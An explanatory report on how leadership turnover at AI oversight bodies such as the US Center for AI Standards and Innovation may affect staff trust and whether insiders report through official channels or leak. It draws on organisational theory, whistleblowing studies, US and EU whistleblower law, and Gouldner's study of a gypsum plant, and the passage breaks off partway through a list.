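# Leadership turnover in AI oversight bodies and how insiders respond outside official channels

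## Leadership turnover, staff trust and official channels: the basic terms

When an artificial intelligence (AI) oversight body changes leaders often, do its staff trust it less? And do they then turn to leaks, open letters, petitions or public resignations instead of official complaint channels? In July 2026 Chris Fall resigned as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests the most advanced AI models, three months after taking the post, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

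### Which bodies oversee AI

In the broad sense, an AI oversight body is an institution, or part of one, whose work includes checking whether AI systems are safe and whether their developers act responsibly. In the strict sense, the term would cover only regulators, which have legal power to demand information, set binding rules and punish violations. The United States has such a regulator for cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with AI, where companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the government.

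CAISI is a testing institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and it evaluates models for safety and capabilities. It also has a part in the administration's framework for testing systems before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress has not passed a general AI law for it to enforce, and the accord that several AI company leaders signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

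CAISI's own position is also weak because no law makes it permanent. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for Congress to codify it as a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. For now, the executive branch has wide freedom to change the body's task and reporting line, and it has already changed the name twice. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

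A publicly funded research institute has even less power to enforce rules. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, does research and advises government, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Inside an AI developer, the board of directors and safety teams are responsible for oversight. The board can usually dismiss the chief executive, but it has no authority outside the company. Safety teams test the company's models and advise on their release, but they work for the executives whose products they judge.

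CAISI, the Turing Institute and the developers are therefore not regulators in the strict sense, which probably affects how their staff behave. An employee of a regulator who objects to a new head's instructions can point to a statute, but one at a testing institute or a developer often has only a mission statement or a company policy, which the leadership may be able to rewrite.

### Turnover, vacancy and acting heads

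Leadership turnover is the repeated replacement of an institution's leaders. A single replacement is a succession. A vacancy is a period in which a leadership post has no permanent holder, even if an acting head is running the institution temporarily. CAISI has had a vacancy since Fall left, with the director of NIST also serving as its acting director.

Turnover is commonly measured by how long heads stay, how many serve in a given period, and what share of the period passes without a permanent head. Agencies can match on one of these measures and differ widely on the others. For example, two hypothetical agencies might each have three permanent directors in 48 months. At Agency A, each director serves 16 months and the next starts the day the last one leaves. At Agency B, each director serves 8 months, and 12 months pass before each successor arrives. Agency A has no vacancies, while Agency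 B spends 24 months, or half the period, without a permanent director.

In general, if *n* permanent heads serve an average of *t* months each within a period of *T* months, and their terms do not overlap, the vacant share of the period is

*v* = 1 − *nt*/*T*

For Agency A this gives 1 − (3 × 16)/48 = 0, and for Agency B 1 − (3 × 8)/48 = 0.5. Calculating vacancy therefore requires knowing how long the heads stayed as well as how many there were. Staff at Agency B may also count more bosses than appear on the official list. If a different person stands in during each gap, staff have worked under five people in four years.

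Job titles don't always show whether a body has a permanent leader. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always intended to be temporary. If so, he was a caretaker with a permanent title, and counting CAISI's vacancy from his resignation starts it three months too late. But the official said this after the resignation became public, when the department had an obvious interest in making it look planned.

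### Three routes for a complaint

An insider is a current or recent employee who knows things about the institution that outsiders don't. An insider with a concern can use an internal channel, which is a reporting route within the institution, such as a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. An external official channel is a reporting route out of the institution that law or rules provide, such as a regulator, a legislature or an inspector general (an independent watchdog attached to a US federal agency). An outside act is an attempt to change or expose something by a route that no procedure provides.

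What separates an outside act from the official routes is procedure, and the walls of the building have little to do with it. Employees who complain to a charity regulator about their trustees have gone to an outsider, but to one whose job includes hearing such complaints, so the channel is external and official. If one of them briefs a reporter anonymously about the same facts, that is an outside act. Some less obvious cases:

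| What the insider does | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes privately to the board about the chief executive | Internal channel | The board supervises the chief executive |
| Gives evidence to a legislative committee | External official channel | The committee's rules provide for witnesses |
| Publishes an open letter to the board | Outside act | No procedure provides for the publication |
| Collects colleagues' signatures on a petition to the director | Outside act | No procedure provides for it, even if the petition stays in the building |
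| Stops work without the union's authorisation | Outside act | The strike bypasses the bargaining procedure |
| Resigns and posts the reasons online | Outside act | The resignation follows procedure, but the post does not |
| Resigns and says nothing | None | The insider has made no complaint |

One episode can involve several of these. If a complaint to a regulator appears in a newspaper, the complaint was made through an official channel, but whoever passed it on acted outside official channels. The complaint and the disclosure may have come from different people with different motives.

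Retaliation means punishing an insider for reporting, and it ranges from dismissal to quiet damage to a career. It can follow a report made through any channel, including an official one. People who speak out may also fear retaliation against others. The two former officials who spoke to Associated Press about CAISI in November 2026 asked for anonymity to protect staff who still worked there.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

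Before insiders choose among these routes, they decide whether to complain at all or simply leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how members and customers respond when an organisation declines. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice a chance to work. In his account, exit weakens voice because people who might have complained leave instead. Those who care most about quality, such as a safety researcher with an offer from a rival laboratory, may be the first to go, which leaves the organisation without its best critics.

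The political theorist Brian Barry criticized the framework in 1974, arguing that loyalty was a filler Hirschman could invoke to explain almost any outcome. He also denied that people must choose between exit and voice, since someone who stays may keep silent. Hirschman himself had assumed that exit was generally no burden unless a person felt loyalty, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He revised this view in light of the protests that followed the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970, recognizing that voice is not always a burden to those who use it. Similarly, when hundreds of colleagues are signing an open letter, some people may want to join for its own sake.

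Public resignations are hard to classify as either exit or voice. Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, describes voice as complaining while one remains a member, and on that wording an employee who quits and then publishes the reasons has only exited. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, defines voice more loosely, as the attempt to improve a relationship through communication, and says that exit and voice do not exclude each other. He had already remarked in the 1970 book that the hippies made their withdrawal from American society so spectacular that it came close to voice.

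The looser definition suits public resignations better, because the person who resigns is often trying to influence those who remain. Under this definition, testing Hirschman's claim that exit reduces voice requires counting silent and public resignations separately.

Hirschman's concept of "voice" includes both speaking privately to a manager and leaking to a newspaper. His theory is therefore much more useful for explaining whether staff speak up than which route they take.

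### Trust in a leader and trust in the institution

The choice of route depends partly on trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. An employee who tells a director about a failed safety test is vulnerable in this sense, because the director may act on the report, suppress it or punish the employee.

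On this account trust rests on three judgements about the other party, together with the truster's general readiness to trust people:

- *Ability* is skill within a particular domain. Staff may trust a director to handle a budget and not to judge a model evaluation.
- *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any selfish motive.
- *Integrity* is the belief that the other party keeps to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

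Each can vary independently of the others. The requirement that the principles be acceptable matters a good deal for oversight bodies, because a director who openly and consistently carries out a new mission will seem to lack integrity to staff who reject that mission, even if the director has told no lies and broken no promises.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with those they distrust when they fear punishment or have no alternative, so staff who don't complain may still distrust their superiors. A superior can also be predictable without being trusted. If a superior reliably punishes whoever brings bad news, staff know what to expect, so they keep bad news to themselves.

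Their model also suggests how turnover might do harm. They propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can judge it from reputation and what others say. Benevolence takes longer to judge, since it shows only in repeated dealings, and it matters more over time. Staff would then have to start this process again with each new leader. At Agency B, where directors stay eight months, staff might never learn whether the director would protect them if they reported a problem. This is an inference from the model, which Mayer and colleagues offered as a set of propositions for others to test.

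Some evidence supports the three judgements. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months. During that time, they ran a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without random assignment) on a new appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and the effect came through employees' perceptions of top management's ability, benevolence and integrity. The study did not examine turnover, but it suggests that procedures can change how much staff trust the people above them. An institution with fair procedures might therefore keep some of that trust when its head changes.

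Any claim about trust needs to specify who trusts whom. Mayer and colleagues built their model for two specific parties and warned that researchers who leave the parties vague tend to shift between levels of analysis. Trust in the institution is the staff's willingness to rely on it to act competently, fairly and by its stated principles, whoever runs it. *Organizational Trust*, which proposes a way to measure this trust, describes it as positive expectations about many members of an organisation, based in part on their roles and relationships. Its five dimensions are competence, openness and honesty, concern for employees, reliability, and identification with the organisation.

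Staff can trust a leader but not the institution, or the reverse, and the effect of a change of leader depends on which they trust. Staff who distrust a new director but trust the board and the complaints procedure have good reason to stay inside official channels. If they trust the director but not the board, they may revolt when the board removes the director. A petition to reinstate a dismissed chief executive is good evidence of support for that person, but poor evidence of whether staff had confidence in the institution before the dismissal.

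### Rival explanations

Suppose a director leaves in March and internal documents reach a newspaper in May. The turnover may have caused the leak because staff lost a superior who listened to them, knew nothing about the successor, or found that an acting head could not settle their grievance. If so, we would expect staff to act outside official channels after leadership changes even when the mission and budget stay the same.

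A change of mission or a round of cuts may have caused both the director's departure and the staff's leak. In that case, the leak would probably have happened even if the director had stayed, and the complaints should be more about the mission or the cuts than about who is in charge.

The outside act may also have caused the turnover. For example, staff may have been briefing reporters against the director since January, which led to the director's departure in March. Comparing when staff learned of the departure with when they acted can settle this. The dates of the announcement and the news story can mislead, because employees often learn of a departure before it is announced and reporters may hold documents for weeks before they publish.

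The first two explanations are harder to separate, because a new head often arrives to carry out a new mission, and events then happen in the same order under both. The anonymous briefing about CAISI is an example. When the two former officials spoke to Associated Press, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Any of these could have moved the two to talk. Associated Press does not say whether they had worked at the centre, so they may not count as insiders.

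The explanations can also combine. A leak may force out a director, and the vacancy may bring more leaks. Well-known cases also tend to make the link between turnover and outside acts look stronger than it is, because a succession that leads to an open letter makes the news, while a body that changes its head three times without public complaint mostly goes unnoticed.

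## How insiders choose between official and unofficial channels

A change of leader can lead to a leak or an open letter only if individual employees decide to act. An employee who notices a problem decides whether to raise it and whom to tell, and faces the same choice again if nothing happens. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, whose work in the 1980s shaped much of the later research, defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people who may be able to act. This definition includes reports to managers as well as to newspapers. It also covers practices that are dangerous but lawful, which matters for AI because few laws address its risks.

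### From noticing a problem to escalating it

Before choosing a channel, an employee has to decide that something is wrong. This is easier for an accountant who finds forged invoices than for a researcher who learns that the company has shortened a safety test but can't tell whether that matters. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Employees of an AI developer can rarely be that sure about a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. When an oversight body's mission changes, its staff may also see misconduct in what a new head considers policy.

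Staff also consider whether the recipient will act on a complaint. They know how a long-serving director treated the last person who complained, but they know little about a new one, and an acting head may leave the complaint for the permanent successor. Staff may therefore stop expecting action even though nobody has treated them badly. But if their old director ignored them, they may expect more from the new one.

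An employee may trust the director to act on a report and still fear retaliation from the manager whose work it criticises. If the director used to protect people who spoke up, the director's departure makes an internal report riskier as well as less likely to lead to action.

These judgements largely determine which channel an insider chooses. Telling a manager usually takes little effort, but the employer then knows who is complaining. Going to a regulator takes more effort and often brings legal protection. Leaking to a reporter can keep the employee anonymous, but the employee loses most of that protection and any control over how the reporter uses the material.

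Many insiders choose between official and unofficial channels several times. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) treated whistleblowing as a drawn-out process and, according to Beri and Baker, found that people tend to turn to a more independent recipient with each attempt. An employee might go from a line manager to the compliance office, then to the board, a regulator and finally a reporter, and might give up at any stage. The timing of a leak is therefore weak evidence of when the dispute began. Someone who leaks soon after a director leaves may have been complaining for a year, and the director may have been the last person inside the organization they still hoped to persuade.

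### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wanted to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. They randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours filling in 58 fields from interviews, newspaper articles and academic work.

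| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | at least 83% |
| Whistleblower met retaliation | 57–67% |
| Whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| Whistleblower doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Whistleblower feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges are wide because the sources often contain too little information about what a whistleblower was thinking. Beri and Baker found doubt about whether anyone would act in 12 cases, no such doubt in 5, and too little information to tell in 13. The share of whistleblowers with doubts could therefore be anywhere from 40% (12 of 30, if none of the 13 had doubts) to 83% (25 of 30, if all of them did). Among the 17 cases with a clear answer, it was 71%.

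Fifteen of the 30 reported internally first. At most five could have made their last report internally, so at least ten of those fifteen later reported externally. This fits the pattern in Vandekerckhove and Phillips. But Beri and Baker count both regulators and newspapers as external, so their figures do not separate reports through official external channels from reports outside official channels. The exception is the four who sought anonymity, all of whom gave their information to journalists or WikiLeaks. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost their anonymity.

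A more serious limit, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that every whistleblower in the sample eventually got results. The study therefore cannot show how many other people stayed silent because of doubt. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could learn about colleagues who had stayed quiet, but those records were too sparse to publish. The sample also consists of famous cases, and a complaint that a manager settles quickly rarely becomes famous, so the share of last reports that went outside is almost certainly higher here than in ordinary workplaces.

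According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), three-quarters of whistleblowers who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations.

Beri and Baker did not measure leadership turnover, but their findings on motive suggest caution in interpreting leaks that follow it. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but at least a third also bore a grudge. A new head easily creates grudges by demoting people or passing them over. If one of those people leaks, the reason may be personal resentment, even when the rest of the staff trust the institution as much as before.

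### Trust in leaders and the willingness to report

Surveys of public servants give more direct evidence on trust, and they include people who never reported anything. *Internal Whistle-Blowing in the Public Service* (Taylor, 2018) combined data from 10,850 Australian Public Service employees in 2013 and 2016 to compare 60 organisations over time. It examined whether internal reporting of ethical violations was related to how trustworthy employees considered their co-workers, supervisors and senior managers. The relationship was strongest for senior managers.

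This result matters for a study of turnover because senior managers are the people being replaced. It is also somewhat surprising, since the immediate supervisor usually hears a complaint first. Perhaps employees think that only senior managers can change anything or stop a reprisal.

Taylor appears to have measured employees' own accounts of past reporting rather than their intention to report. This is the better measure, since people who say they would speak up do not always do so. But it covers only internal reports. If employees lose trust in senior managers and report less internally, they may be leaking more or saying nothing, and her result is compatible with both. Trust could also be a result of reporting, if managers earned it by handling earlier reports well.

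Caillier and Sa (2017), in *Do transformational-oriented leadership and transactional-oriented leadership have an impact on whistle-blowing attitudes?*, followed US federal agencies over time and compared two styles of leadership. Transformational leaders try to inspire staff with a shared purpose, while transactional leaders rely on rewarding and correcting performance. Both styles increased employees' sense that they could disclose wrongdoing without retaliation, and the transformational style had the larger effect. Caillier and Sa measured this sense of safety, which corresponds to only one step of the decision, but did not measure reporting or the intention to report.

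Neither study measured turnover, but together they suggest that its effect depends heavily on who the new leader is. An agency that replaces a distrusted director with a trusted one should receive more internal reports. Frequent turnover could still do damage if staff need time to judge each new head, as Mayer and colleagues' model of trust implies, but neither study tested this.

### A worked example

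The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an employee values getting a problem fixed at 100. If a route has a chance *p* of success and costs the employee *c* in effort, stress and the risk of retaliation, its value is

*V* = 100*p* − *c*

Silence is worth 0. The table shows how the choice changes as the employee loses confidence in the people inside.

| Situation | Inside route | Outside route | Best choice |
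|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted director is in post | 50 − 10 = 40 | 60 − 35 = 25 | Report inside |
| The director leaves | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 35 = 25 | Go outside |
| Hardly anyone inside would act, and the employer is hunting for leakers | 5 − 10 = −5 | 60 − 70 = −10 | Stay silent |

In the second row, the departure cuts the chance of success inside from 50% to 20%, which makes the outside route the better choice even though nothing about it has changed. In the third row, the inside chance falls to 5% and the outside cost doubles to 70. Both routes now have negative values, so the employee says nothing. Resigning quietly would be as good as staying silent if it cost nothing, and better if a rival were offering a more attractive job. Lost trust can therefore lead employees to stay silent or resign as well as leak, and if an institution has no leaks, its staff may trust it or may have given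 up.

Staff switch abruptly from official to unofficial channels. Under these assumptions, official channels remain the better choice as long as their chance of success is above 35%. A change of leader that lowers the chance from 50% to 40% has no visible effect, but another that lowers it to 30% leads to a leak. Staff may therefore tolerate several changes of leader and then react to one that looks no worse than the others.

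An employee can also try one route and then the other, which the table doesn't cover. If a failed attempt doesn't change the odds or downsides of the remaining route, then with the trusted director in post, starting inside is worth 40 + 0.5 × 25 = 52.5 and starting outside is worth 25 + 0.4 × 40 = 41. After the director leaves, the values are 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 and 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 29. Starting inside is still slightly better, because an internal complaint has little downside.

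That changes if complaining makes the employee a suspect in any later leak. Suppose it raises the penalty for leaking later from 35 to 40. Complaining internally first is then worth 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, and the employee skips that step. A rise in the number of people who leak without complaining first would be better evidence of lost trust than a rise in leaks alone.

### What the law protects

The law can change insiders' choices by making some channels safer than others. In the United States, it mostly reduces the risk of using official channels, while leaking remains risky.

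Most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is the main protection for whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the section forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. It also forbids company policies that prevent such reports. Its main gap is that it does not cover dangers that break no law. In LawAI's example, a company's own tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any rule, an employee who warns the government is not protected. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter raised the same objection.

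California filled part of this gap with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. The final text protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer on another team who finds the same danger has to rely on section 1102.5 and show that the report concerned a violation of law.

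Contracts and trade secret law limit these protections further. Companies often require staff to sign broad nondisclosure agreements, and LawAI notes that such an agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it. Since 2016, a federal statute has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets, but only when they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who discloses trade secrets to a reporter.

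Staff of a federal body such as CAISI are generally protected by the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal civil servants. LawAI describes the Act's standard as similar to that of Illinois, where employees can report a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if no one has broken a law. The law therefore gives a government tester who warns about a dangerous model broader protection than it gives many of the people who built the model. In practice, whether that protection works depends on the bodies that enforce it, some of which lost their leaders after 2017.

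Financial rewards can lead employees to report outside their company early. In 2024 the Justice Department began a pilot programme that pays individuals a share of what it recovers, but only for information it does not already have. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to corporate clients, points out that this gives employees a reason to contact the department before they tell their company. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but its awards fell steeply in the 2025 fiscal year, to $60 million. Even before that, few tips led to awards. In the 2024 fiscal year the commission received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, Beri and Baker report. Many of those tips were of no use, but an employee with good evidence might still doubt that anyone would read it.

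#### The federal AI whistleblower bill

A US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would close several of these gaps. It would forbid discrimination against current and former employees and contractors who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The first term covers lapses that could let someone steal a company's technology. The second includes breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no financial rewards.

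Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill then went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, where only one of 23 members has co-sponsored it, and the committee had taken no action by June 2026. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, Legal 500 reported.

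The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate House package could replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, with federal rules. The package's final wording would decide whether the whistleblower provisions in California's law, SB 53, survive.

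#### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also barred retaliation against people who report such breaches. Unlike the American rules, the directive protects some disclosures to the press, for instance when an earlier official report has led to no action or when the public faces imminent danger. People who leak in those circumstances have a legal defence they would probably lack in California.

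### What companies offer their own staff

Internal channels at AI developers depend mostly on company policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades the safety practices of AI companies, sent developers a questionnaire about their internal channels. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined.

All four companies said that the people who handle whistleblowing can open investigations on their own initiative, even into senior management, and can bring in outside experts without approval. If so, a change of chief executive should not close the channel. xAI's policy covers only violations of law. The other three companies also accept reports that the company has broken its own safety framework, reports of credible safety concerns that involve no specific policy violation, and reports of pressure to suppress such concerns.

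The questionnaire also covered disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, after internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the answer that promised full protection, but OpenAI's accompanying note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. OpenAI also said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, though they allow reports inside the company and to regulators. An OpenAI employee who briefs a journalist could therefore be unprotected, despite the company's answer.

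Deadlines matter too, because an employee who hears nothing may conclude that nobody is acting. Two companies told the institute that they set no timetable for acknowledging or resolving a report. Another promised to acknowledge reports within 7 days, give an outcome within 90, and let whistleblowers go to regulators if it missed those deadlines.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and staff have had few ways to check them. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign for companies to publish their policies. Of the six companies it examined, only OpenAI had already done so, and only after public criticism of its exit agreements. None of the major companies published figures on how many reports they received or the outcomes. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports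 that one unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. It also reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI later updated their policies, and that both had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

### What AI insiders have told AIWI

*Call on AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former employees of leading AI developers. Many did not know about their company's reporting system, did not understand it or did not trust it. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Employees also suspected that a report would achieve nothing.

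These remarks closely match the steps of the decision, but they are weak evidence of how common the views are. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and it was campaigning for better policies at the time. Employees who distrust their employer are also more likely to speak to an organisation that helps whistleblowers. None of the remarks mentions a change of leadership.

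Any company will find it hard to dispel the fear of subtle consequences, because colleagues rarely learn why someone left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and most of her colleagues probably can't either. If they believe the company punished her, they will see internal reporting as riskier, whether or not they are right.

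AIWI has also collected published cases, and in March 2026 it had summaries of six involving named insiders at AI and technology companies. In four, the insider complained internally before going outside the company. Shane Jones, for example, raised concerns within Microsoft about violent images from its image generator before going to regulators and the public, and he still works there. AIWI lists the other two cases, those of Frances Haugen at Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, as external only. Four out of six is close to the share of SEC award recipients who first reported internally, though six well-known cases can't establish a rate.

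A further 16 cases involve anonymous sources at AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI took them from public reports, so they include only concerns that had already reached the outside, and it did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. In one case, members of xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company had not acted on them. Another concerns a tool that OpenAI built to identify which employees had access to leaked information, using their internal messages and email. Such a tool makes leaking riskier, as in the third row of the worked example, but doesn't make internal reports more likely to succeed, so staff who distrust both routes may say nothing.

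Only a broader survey could show how many employees are in that position. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up, which channels they use and how their companies evaluate concerns. The listed topics do not include leadership changes. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and had promised a report, but it does not appear to have published any results.

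## A change of manager and an unofficial strike: Gouldner's gypsum plant

A field study of an American factory followed a change of manager, from the old manager's death in 1948 to an unofficial strike in 1950. The surveys of whistleblowing described so far did not ask about changes of leader. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner and a team of researchers studied the factory, a rural plant that mined gypsum and made wallboard from it, until 1951. Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) examines the new manager and his rules, and a companion book, *Wildcat Strike* (1954), examines the strike. The names in his account, including those of the General Gypsum Company and its managers, are fictitious, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*.

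### The indulgency pattern

Under the old manager, known as Old Doug, the plant had few rules and supervisors rarely enforced them. Workers could take wallboard for their own use, and managers overlooked absences, which were common at harvest time because many of the men also farmed. Workers could use company time and tools for private repairs, which they called "government jobs", and injured men could recover on light duties in the sample room. Gouldner called this arrangement the indulgency pattern. Managers were lenient, and in return workers cooperated and did a fair day's work.

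The company's contract with the union did not provide for this leniency, but workers came to expect it because managers had allowed it for years. A manager who withdrew it could truthfully say he was only applying the rules, but the workers saw this as breaking an understanding.

Supervisors usually ignored some rules. They enforced the smoking ban, for example, only when the safety inspector visited. Workers accepted enforcement of the plant's safety rules, which they and the managers had agreed on together. They resented rules that one side imposed on the other and backed with punishment, such as the later rule against absenteeism.

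### Why a new manager turned to rules

Headquarters chose Vincent Peele to succeed Old Doug and expected him to raise production. He brought in new rules and formal discipline, ended the government jobs, restricted movement between jobs, closed the sample room to injured workers and had supervisors watch the men more closely.

Gouldner thought a succession tends to produce formal rules because of the successor's position. Old Doug could get things done through people who knew him and owed him favours, but Peele had no such ties. Peele knew that his superiors would judge him by impersonal measures such as output, and he could not be sure of the supervisors he had inherited, who were used to the old ways. He replaced some of Old Doug's lieutenants, which Gouldner called "strategic replacement", and used rules to control the rest.

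In *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, a critical rereading of the two books, Burawoy (1982) explains that rules helped Peele justify unpopular decisions and check on subordinates he distrusted. They also made him less dependent on headquarters, presumably because a manager who can point to a rule has less need to ask for backing.

Rules helped supervisors as well. A foreman could punish a man for breaking a known rule without seeming to act out of spite, and he could use occasional spot checks to see whether the men were complying. He could also overlook a breach now and then in exchange for cooperation, which he could not have offered to do if there were no rule to enforce.

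In Gouldner's analysis, rules contained the tension in the plant without removing its cause. Workers who had cooperated out of goodwill lost much of their motivation when the leniency ended. They did less, so managers supervised them more closely, which made the workers more resentful.

This did not happen underground, where the miners worked for the same manager but successfully resisted the rule against absenteeism. Gouldner put this down to their solidarity and to the danger of the work, which made resistance seem legitimate. Burawoy points out that mining is also too unpredictable to supervise in detail, and that the miners apparently earned a group piece rate, which encouraged them to organise their own work. Whichever explanation is right, the effect of the succession depended partly on how much the new manager needed each group's cooperation.

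### A complaint with no official route

The plant had an internal channel for alleged breaches of the contract. A worker could file a grievance through the union, and management was obliged to deal with it. Gouldner distinguished these grievances from what he called complaints, which concerned expectations that the contract did not mention. The workers' objection to losing the indulgency pattern was a complaint in this sense, so the union could not file a grievance demanding that foremen ignore absences again.

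Workers could therefore defend the old arrangement only indirectly, by working more slowly, striking without authorisation, or turning their anger into a demand that the contract did cover, such as higher wages. Before the company installed new machinery, one worker had predicted that if managers got tough, the men would ask for more money, because "the pay is like a balance for the working conditions".

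For Gouldner, a wage claim could be a respectable substitute for a complaint about how managers treated people. Burawoy thinks the conflict was about pay and effort from the start, since workers and the company each wanted more from the other without giving more in return. The worker's remark fits both readings. If Gouldner is right, a more considerate manager might have prevented the strike, but on Burawoy's account any manager who sped up the machines would have faced resistance.

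The stated demand of an unofficial protest may therefore not reflect its cause. The distinction between grievances and complaints also applies beyond factories. For example, an employee of a Californian AI developer who worries about a danger that breaks no law may find that official channels do not cover the concern.

Workers also complained of what Gouldner called the "run-around", in which managers put them off without settling anything. He considered this complaint characteristic of wildcat strikes, which are strikes without union authorisation. Beri and Baker found similar doubts among well-known whistleblowers about whether anyone would act. The workers at Gouldner's plant, however, doubted a procedure that worked as designed for contract violations but did not cover their main objection.

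### The events before the strike

The workers walked out about two years after Peele, the new manager, began enforcing the old rules. By then he had left, and his successor, whom Gouldner called Landman, was in charge. The publisher's description of *Wildcat Strike* (1955), a later edition of the book, dates the strike to 1950. *Wildcat strikes at the Gypsum Plant*, a University of Bergamo teaching summary, simplifies this to a new manager enforcing the old rules, with "immediate" results and a walkout.

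| Period | Events at the plant |
|---|---|
| Shortly before Old Doug's death | The company begins installing $1.5 million of new machinery |
| 1948 | Old Doug dies and Peele takes over |
| 1948–50 | Peele tightens the rules and replaces lieutenants; Landman later succeeds him |
| 1950 | The workers strike without authorisation |
| After the strike | The two sides reach a compromise that adds more formal procedures |

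Gouldner identified five sources of trouble just before the strike:

- The company transferred an urgent export order to the plant from another of its plants, where workers were on strike. This made the men think about striking and brought out anger they already felt.
- A travelling engineer from the company behaved aggressively towards the union's chief steward.
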